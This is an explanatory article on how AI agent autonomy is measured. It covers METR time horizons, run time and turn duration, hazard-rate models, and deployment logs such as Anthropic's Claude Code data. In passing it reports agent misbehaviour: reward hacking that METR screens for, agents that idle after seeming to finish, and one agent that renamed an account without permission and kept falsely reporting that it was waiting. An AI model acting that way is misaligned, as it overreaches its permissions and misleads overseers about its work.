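# Human task duration and agent run time as measures of AI agent autonomy

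## What an hour of agent autonomy can mean

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks through other software, for instance by writing code and running it. Researchers and companies often measure the autonomy of these agents in hours, which can mean either the time a skilled human would need for the task or the time the agent spends on it.

Human task duration and agent run time can differ greatly for the same piece of work. The research institute Epoch AI developed the benchmark *MirrorCode* with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In one *MirrorCode* task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, without access to the source code. This took the model 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks without AI assistance.

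The 14-hour run time was measured, but the human time is Epoch AI's estimate. At 40 working hours a week, that estimate comes to 80 to 680 hours. The conversion ratio, which is the human's time divided by the agent's time on the same task, is therefore roughly 6 to 49. The rebuilt program also failed one of 2,001 tests, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that some memory of the original code, which is public, helped the model. Even so, the run could defensibly be described as half a day of work or as four months of it.

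### The basic terms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each action an agent takes through software, such as running a command or editing a file, is a tool call.

The harness is the software that feeds the model its input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. In MirrorCode's simple harness, Epoch AI gives the model a command line, a text editor and a tool that runs the visible tests. For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI caps each attempt at seven days and 10 billion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about a short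 word or part of one. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

Four terms concern time:

- **Human task duration** is the time a skilled human needs to complete a task without AI help. It belongs to the task, so it stays the same whichever agent makes the attempt.
- **Time horizon** belongs to the agent. It is the human task duration at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.
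- **Run time** is the clock time that passes while an agent works on a task.
- **Turn duration** is the run time from the moment an agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. One session can contain many turns.

Clock time is only one way to measure the length of a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also count tool calls, tokens, changes to outside systems and the number of agents taking part, and these measures do not necessarily rise together. Runs of Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple, so a very high token count may accompany only modest difficulty.

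### Three questions behind one figure

The statement that an agent "worked autonomously for two hours" can mean that the task would take a person two hours, that the agent ran for two hours, or that no human stepped in for two hours.

Suppose a skilled engineer needs two hours to fix a bug, and an agent fixes it in a single 20-minute run while its user does something else. The first row of the table shows this case, and each later row changes one circumstance.

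| Invented case | Human task duration | Run time | Longest stretch without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uninterrupted run | 2 hours | 20 min | 20 min |
| The same model, generating text 2.5 times as fast | 2 hours | 8 min | 8 min |
| The agent's tests wait an hour in a queue | 2 hours | 80 min | 80 min |
| The agent asks a question halfway and gets an instant reply | 2 hours | 20 min | 10 min |
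| Two attempts fail and the user restarts the agent each time | 2 hours | 60 min | 20 min |
| A newer model fixes a harder bug | 8 hours | 20 min | 20 min |

The speed-up is realistic, since Anthropic mentions a Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. If the agent spends all of the 20 minutes generating text, Fast Mode cuts its run time to 8 minutes. Measured by run time, the agent then looks less autonomous, although the same model has fixed the same bug with no more help than before.

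Waiting has the opposite effect. An hour in a queue adds an hour to the agent's run time and nothing to what the agent achieved. A human would have to wait in that queue too, but the human time in a benchmark is set beforehand, and here the two hours assume a free test server. Wang and colleagues describe a real run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, through the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It sent the question to the wrong person. For its remaining 81 steps it reported that it was still waiting for an answer, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The agent's only effects on the outside world were the misdirected message and an account that it had renamed without permission, yet a log showing 98 actions and no human intervention would suggest a fairly independent agent.

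Mistakes lengthen runs as well. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Runs can also include idle time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set period and timed them with a clock the agents could not alter. Some agents appeared to finish and then slept until the period was over.

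An agent can also run for a long time on easy work if there is enough of it. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split the problems among themselves. An agent working through all of them might run unattended for days, even though no single problem would take a human more than an hour.

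Run time is perhaps most misleading for the harder bug. The newer model fixes it in 20 minutes, while an engineer would need a full working day. The human task duration is four times that of the original bug, but the run time is the same. When the agent stops to ask its question, the time it works without a human halves, while the task's difficulty and the total run time don't change. A log of turn durations would show two 10-minute turns instead of one 20-minute turn.

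### Why neither clock measures autonomy directly

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic says it uses the word autonomy "somewhat informally" to mean how far an agent works without a human directing or supervising it. An agent at the low end does exactly what someone has explicitly asked for, while one at the high end decides what to do and how, with little or no human involvement. Autonomy in this sense depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the design of the product, so it is not a fixed property of the model. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user by default to approve each action. If the user switches that off, the same model has more autonomy when working on the same bug.

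Human task duration cannot reflect such a change because it describes the task, not how the agent is deployed. A time horizon does describe the agent, but METR measures it in tests where no human takes part, so it cannot show how much freedom users give the agent in practice.

Turn duration comes closer to measuring autonomy, since a human interruption ends a turn, but Anthropic still calls it an imperfect proxy. More capable models may shorten turns by doing the same work faster, and subagents (helper agents that a main agent runs in parallel) shorten them by getting more done at once. More ambitious requests make turns longer. A log of turn durations shows only the net effect of these changes, and it doesn't show what the user was doing. A 30-minute turn looks the same whether the user had gone to lunch or was reading every command, ready to interrupt.

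Short actions can also be very autonomous. In the same study, Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10. Calls that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and calls that moved reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9. These scores are rough, and Anthropic treats them as useful only for comparison, but they match the definition of autonomy more closely than any duration does.

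Other researchers define autonomy differently, and the definition affects which measure of time seems relevant. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as the most complex task that an agent can handle without human help at a chosen success rate. This is close in form to a time horizon, but the paper objects to using human completion time as the measure because it reflects the ability of the people who did the task as well as the task's demands. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) defines autonomy as the share of decisions that an agent makes without a person, and treats the length of the run, in actions, tokens or clock time, as a separate dimension. This is much nearer to Anthropic's sense. The disagreement is over whether autonomy is something an agent is capable of or something that people let it have, and a definition based on capability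 excludes the second possibility.

### What METR says a time horizon is not

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it publishes its current estimates, METR explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, rather than how long an AI spends on it or can act autonomously. A note by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, which METR published in January 2026, repeats the point at the top of a list of misreadings. It describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success. Serial labour is work in which each step depends on the one before, as when an engineer debugs a complex system and every fix exposes a new problem.

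According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a human would revise it repeatedly, and they look fewer things up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore spend well under an hour on a task that it solves and that takes a human two hours. METR does not report exact run times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and the company that serves the model.

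A time horizon also does not set an upper limit on run time. How long an agent runs in a test depends partly on how much the tester is willing to pay. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many existing software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task, and their runs last minutes or at most hours. A single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600.

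Two figures for Claude systems of late 2025 often appear together. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in Claude Code was about 42 minutes, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. Anthropic also presented the two figures together but warned that they are not directly comparable, because METR's figure measures a human's time on a task and Anthropic's measures an agent's time in a turn.

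## Benchmarks that measure tasks in human hours

The time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 is calculated from how long people took on a collection of tasks and how often the model completed them. The calculation does not use the time the model took. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since enlarged the collection of tasks while keeping the basic procedure.

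### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's current collection, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One task rated at eight hours is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The longest would take a person about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, so people and agents attempt the same thing.

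METR hires professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and work in the same software environment as the agents. For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues recorded the baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

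METR calculates a task's human duration as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Suppose one engineer finishes a task in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after three. METR leaves out the third attempt, multiplies the other two durations and takes the square root, which gives two hours. An ordinary average would give two and a half. Some people take several times as long as others on the same task, and a single slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it raises the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts the success of AI models better.

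Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and counts every run as a success or a failure. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without really doing the task. METR then fits this curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human task duration, and h and β are parameters fitted by logistic regression on the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% probability of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 4^(−1/β).

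As an invented example, take an agent that attempts five tasks of 30 minutes, five of two hours and five of eight hours. With six runs per task, that makes 30 runs at each length. The agent succeeds in 24 of the 30-minute runs, 15 of the two-hour runs and 6 of the eight-hour runs. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 passes exactly through these results:

- At 30 minutes, 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 80%.
- At two hours, 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%.
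- At eight hours, 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

The agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The real fit also gives less weight to each task in a group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. For example, each task in a group of four counts half as much as a task that isn't in a group.

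The 80% horizon depends on results across all task lengths, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. METR warns that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at hard tasks. Suppose a new version of the invented agent succeeds in 12 of the eight-hour runs instead of 6, and does as well as before on the shorter tasks. Refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon from two hours to about 3 hours 14 minutes, but lowers the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to about 21. The 80% horizon falls only because the curve becomes flatter to fit the better results on long tasks.

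### How soft the human hour is

A baseliner lacks the background knowledge that a regular employee has. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The comparison covers only four issues, but the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

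METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An experienced employee might finish it much faster, so a time horizon can greatly overstate how much of that employee's day an agent could replace.

Some of the measured time has little to do with the task itself. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of baseliners and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

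METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that last eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. Across the whole collection, 29% of the tasks have expert estimates instead of timings, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Such estimates can be far off. For SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark, annotators judged that four fixes would each take less than 15 minutes. When Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on them, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer who knew the code a little, so the contractors' lack of context probably explains part of the difference.

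Some human baselines for long tasks measure the score people reached in a set time, not how long they took to finish. In RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks within METR's collection, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR therefore rates these tasks at eight hours and uses the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark. The RE-Bench participants were also allowed to use AI tools, unlike the people who provided baselines for the other tasks.

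Leaving out failed attempts tends to make tasks look shorter, because the people who would have needed the most time often give up. In the two collections with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because many seemed unrelated to difficulty. For instance, the payment scheme gave people a reason to abandon a task and try a more promising one.

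An alternative is survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics. It would treat the engineer who gave up after three hours as evidence that the task can take more than three hours. METR researcher David Rein, interviewed on the AXRP podcast (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*), thinks this would need more attempts per task than METR has. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts per task at about four.

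METR estimates that using an arithmetic mean would raise the averages in the real data by about 25%. The baseliners' lack of context makes tasks look longer and leaving out failures makes them look shorter, but nobody has measured the net effect.

These errors matter less for the growth rate of time horizons than for their absolute length. METR reports that adding random noise to the human times barely changed its results, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. Consistently overestimating or underestimating the human times for long tasks would be more serious, since it could make the newest models appear to improve faster or slower than they are.

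Human completion time, even if measured perfectly, would not capture everything that makes a task hard. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan points out that multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation each take a few minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replies that METR wants to factor out expertise. His rough intuition is that task length captures the number of actions a task requires, though he calls that idea "mushy".

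Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

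### The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 16-hour limit

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR computed the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random and fitting the curve again each time. The interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks are in the collection, but not errors in the human times. METR's January 2026 note says that its author has no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

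Later that month, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. The estimates for some other models changed much more. GPT-5 went from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. All these figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

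In the latest logged update to its tracker, on 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian also gave Claude Mythos as the last model on METR's chart. The tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without an estimate.

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks around that length, including many that the agent fails. Its collection has few tasks longer than 16 hours, and the durations of most of its long tasks are only estimates. Results of 20 or 40 hours could therefore depend on a few runs on a few tasks. Some researchers leave such values out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, excludes models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits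 a trend to METR's data.

High reliability is even harder to measure than long duration. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Otherwise, broken tasks might keep an agent from ever reaching 99%, even at very short lengths.

### Why a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task

METR measures human time in working hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so the 16-hour limit corresponds to two working days. The hours also have to be serial work, so METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task.

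Suppose an agent solves each of those problems with 90% probability. It will get about 900 right, and somebody can redo the other 100 without touching the rest. METR would describe this agent poorly if it counted the whole batch as one task, whether it required every answer to be correct or accepted 900. The first rule would give the agent a 0.9^1000 chance of success, which is practically zero. The second would make it appear able to do a thousand-hour task, although it had never dealt with anything longer than an hour.

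METR applies the same reasoning to searching for hidden items in a text of 10 million words, since a large team could divide the text and finish quickly. Extra people can't shorten a difficult debugging job this way, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

Time horizons can't be added across agents. Ten agents that each complete a separate eight-hour task have together done work that would take a human 80 hours, but this isn't evidence that any of them could complete an 80-hour task.

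The real tasks only roughly fit this idea of serial work. In the AXRP interview, Rein describes a task where the agent must defeat a modified version of MD5, an old method of computing digital fingerprints for files. He says the task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions, and he thinks its human duration is an estimate. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that occupy people for months involve collaboration. METR therefore writes in its note that it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean that an AI can do a long project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one completely alone.

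### Can the curve show when an agent will fail?

The hours on METR's curve measure how long tasks take humans. The curve looks like a survival curve, which shows what share of a group is still alive, or still working, after a given time. But the points along METR's curve come from different tasks, and METR scores each run only at the end, so the data do not show when during a run an agent fails. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent tends to break down after five hours of running.

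A more careful version of the idea comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute that a human would need. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent has not failed yet. If it is constant, success follows the same pattern as radioactive decay:

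P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

The 50% horizon h is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. One would expect this if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step meant failing the task. The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

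Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic one while being simpler, but he called the evidence "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal comparison. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

P(success) = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He put k at about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for humans.

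The three curves differ greatly away from the 50% point. The table compares them for an agent with a two-hour horizon, using β = 1 for the logistic curve and k = 0.6 for the Weibull curve.

| Curve | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 80% | 20% | 73 seconds |
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 104 seconds |
| Weibull | 74% | 20% | 6 seconds |

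The logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree on tasks from 30 minutes to 8 hours, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. In Hamilton's fits to the real data, they differed by a factor of about 20. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord found the Weibull curve more plausible in advance and concluded that nobody knows which is right.

In the November preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) disputes the inference from a falling curve to a falling hazard. Zhao argues that a curve fitted across many tasks cannot show how the risk of failure changes within one of them, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

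Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and that each task has a constant hazard. As task length rises from zero to one hour, average success falls from 100% to 71%, a relative drop of 29%. As it rises from eight to nine hours, average success falls from 25% to 23%, a relative drop of only about 9%. The hazard appears to decline only because nearly all the agent's successes at the longer lengths come from easy tasks.

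Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao shows that, under standard assumptions about how difficulty varies, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 across tasks is compatible with any value of k from 0.6 upwards within them. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the same curve more precisely would not determine which.

There is good evidence that difficulty varies this much. If METR's fitted curve gave the right probability for every task and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

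Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a two-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a four-hour task succeeds. The matching single task is shorter than four hours if the hazard rises and longer if it falls. Zhao uses this relationship to estimate the direction of change from METR's published runs. The estimate assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of difficulties does not change with task length.

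No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. In the older data, all five of the strongest models showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which reduces the risk that shared technical problems made the outcomes agree. In the newer data, Zhao could make this comparison for five of the strongest models, and it pointed to a rising hazard for three of them. When Zhao compared all runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans therefore makes the hazard estimates uncertain too.

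The negative half of Zhao's argument is much stronger than the positive half. It follows from long-established results in survival analysis, and the mixture above shows the basic problem. The positive half, the evidence for a rising hazard, depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. It also comes from a single-author preprint in which AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, although Zhao reports checking the proofs and results.

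Interpreting any of these curves as the progress of a single run requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. METR's data contain each task at only one length, so they cannot be used to test this assumption. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on nested portions of the same task, each longer than the last, and inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

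## Deployment logs that measure run time, tool calls and tokens

Deployment logs record when an agent started and stopped, which tools it called, and how many tokens it read and wrote, whereas benchmarks usually keep only the outcome of a run. Companies and researchers collect these logs while people use agents for their own work. The logs contain no human timings, because nobody repeats the work by hand for comparison.

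### Anthropic's turn clock

Anthropic's February 2026 study draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. Its Claude Code figures measure the duration of individual turns, so timing stops at every question or interruption and restarts from zero when Claude resumes work.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the previous few months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Anthropic would expect this stability in a fast-growing product, because new users have less experience and give the agent less freedom.

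By contrast, the seven-day average of the 99.9th percentile turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's summary describes this as a change in the "longest-running sessions", but the figure measures individual turns, so a session of many short turns could last all day without affecting it.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models don't fully explain it, and suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved. The smooth rise is reasonable evidence against an immediate effect of each release, but users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, in which case a gain in capability would also look gradual.

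The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic offers two likely reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

New users could lower the 99.9th percentile turn duration even if existing users ran the agent exactly as before. Suppose users produce 100,000 turns a day and 100 of them last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. New users then add 100,000 much shorter turns a day. The 99.9th percentile is now the duration that 200 turns exceed, which is below 45 minutes because only 100 turns last longer than that.

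Anthropic also studied its own employees' use of Claude Code. From August to December, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Counting interventions is arguably a more direct test of independence than timing turns. However, Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged whether they had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

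People supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for problems. Interrupting early shortens a turn, so turn duration can fall when supervision improves.

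### What a turn leaves out

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Because each question ends a turn, Anthropic's measure of run time tends to split the hardest work into more pieces. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to let the user choose between approaches (35% of cases), which does not necessarily mean it was unable to continue.

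Corrections also spread one task over several turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool. After about 46% of prompts, the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Each of these messages began a new turn on a task the agent hadn't yet completed to the user's satisfaction. The 46% is approximate because a language model labelled the messages, and in a test it agreed with people only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

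Turn duration also understates the work done when subagents run in parallel. Three subagents that work in parallel for ten minutes do 30 minutes of work in a ten-minute turn. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent.

Slow tools make turns longer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) presents logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their daily work. Tools accounted for about 60% of the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer. The 4% of tool calls that took longer than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. A faster test server could therefore shorten many of the longest turns without any change to the agent.

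Some of this tool time is time spent waiting for the user. In these logs, Claude Code asks a question through a tool call, which can stay open for minutes until the user replies, and the request continues throughout. Baumann and colleagues likewise end a turn only when the agent gives its response, so a question doesn't end it. The same pause can therefore shorten turns in Anthropic's data and lengthen them in these two datasets.

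### Single tool calls on Anthropic's API

Other companies build agents that send requests to Claude through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it cannot measure how long those agents run. Instead, it sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude classify each one using the instructions and conversation that preceded it.

A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the tool calls, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67% of calls) than for minimal ones (87%). The human involvement shares are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved.

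Sampling calls gives more weight to agents that take many steps, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose one agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug and another makes two calls to answer a customer. If each handles 100 requests, bug fixing makes up half of the requests but 99% of the calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls in Anthropic's sample, but its share of tasks may have been much smaller.

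The same problem affects the figure for irreversible actions. If an agent looks up 124 records and then emails a customer in every task, only one in 125 of its calls (0.8%) is irreversible, but every task has an irreversible effect. The share of irreversible calls is therefore a poor guide to the share of tasks with irreversible effects.

### Turns, sessions and tasks

Logs are hard to compare because researchers use the same words for different units. In *CacheWise* (2026), a paper on running coding agents efficiently, a turn is one request to the model, and an agent may make many requests while handling one message. *Codified Context* (2026), which describes one software project, counts 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 "autonomous agent turns". Anthropic's definition would give roughly one turn per prompt.

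*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run on GitHub's servers. It uses "task" for the whole assignment and "session" for each execution of the agent. Other researchers would usually call the assignment a session and each execution a turn.

| Source | One call to the model | Work that follows one user message | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | Turn | Session |
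| Zhu and colleagues | Step | Request | Session |
| Richards and colleagues | – | Session | Task |
| *CacheWise* | Turn | – | Session |

Mixing up sessions and requests can reverse a comparison. Richards and colleagues found that agents on GitHub averaged 45.6 tool calls per session. A session on GitHub corresponds to what Zhu and colleagues call a request, and their requests averaged 10.8 tool calls, so the agents on GitHub made about four times as many. If the GitHub sessions were compared with Zhu and colleagues' sessions, which averaged 101.4 tool calls, the agents on GitHub would instead appear to make less than half as many.

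The size of a dataset also depends on the unit counted. According to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft researchers studied logs of GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, that contained 13.5 million conversations with 95.1 million turns. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) lists 761 million model calls for the same study. The logs average about seven turns per conversation and eight calls per turn.

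The software sometimes determines what researchers can count. Of the four Microsoft 365 products covered in *Understanding KV Residency*, one has an empty turn counter and another records tool and session events instead of model calls. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) reports that a developer who tags Copilot in a GitHub comment starts a new session, but that since August 2025 the agent has not responded to comments that don't tag it. Changing such a rule can change the number of sessions even if people ask for the same work.

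Richards and colleagues found a clear recording artefact. From 24 November to 8 December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review, a type that was rare at other times. GitHub still offers code review, so it probably recorded these requests as agent sessions only briefly. Anyone who counted sessions without checking their type would have seen a sudden surge in use.

Session length is an even worse measure of run time than turn duration. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the average session lasted 8.2 hours, but the agent spent 92% of that time waiting for the user. The median session lasted about five minutes, and a few sessions that people left open for days raised the average. When they capped each pause at one hour, the average fell to 1.8 hours. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found that sessions in 24-hour logs from three applications were idle for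 much longer than they were active.

In a later report on how expertise affects people's use of Claude Code, Anthropic used the session as its unit and analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but this figure measures people's use of the product, not how long an agent worked independently.

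### Run times in other logs

Several other datasets report how long agents take to respond. The software company Jellyfish analysed its customers' use of Claude Code, and Zed, which makes a code editor, publishes figures for agents that people run in the editor.

| Source | What the clock measures | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of work until the agent finishes, asks or the user interrupts | About 45 s | – | – | Under 25 min, rising to over 45 min |
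| Baumann and colleagues | User prompt until the agent's response, Claude Code only | About 20 s | Under 1.5 min | – | 55 min |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model and tool time for one request | 38 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | – |
| Jellyfish Research | Minutes between human inputs, including idle gaps | 1 min | – | 27 min | 94 min |
| Zed | Request until completion, six agents | 41–63 s | About 4–7 min | – | – |

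The medians are all about a minute or less. Because they come from different products and groups of users, this is fairly strong evidence that a typical turn is short. Jellyfish's agreement with the others is less exact than it looks, because its method counts whole minutes and adds one, making one minute the lowest possible value.

The longest turns vary much more. One request in a hundred took over 43.9 minutes for the developers in *TraceLab*, while only one turn in a thousand lasted about that long in Anthropic's measurements. The difference could be partly because the 43 *TraceLab* developers used agents to build and test computer systems, or because their logs include the time agents spent waiting for answers. *SWE-chat* may miss some failures, because its logging tool publishes a session only when the developer commits work from it.

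Zed's *Agent Metrics* includes Codex and Cursor's agent, which broadens the comparison beyond Anthropic's product. However, Zed collects data only from users who have opted in, and only when they run these agents in its editor, so its figures don't describe all use of Codex or Cursor.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes its overall percentiles as session durations, but it defines elapsed minutes as a measure of turns. In one of its examples of long runs, an agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. In another, an agent repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

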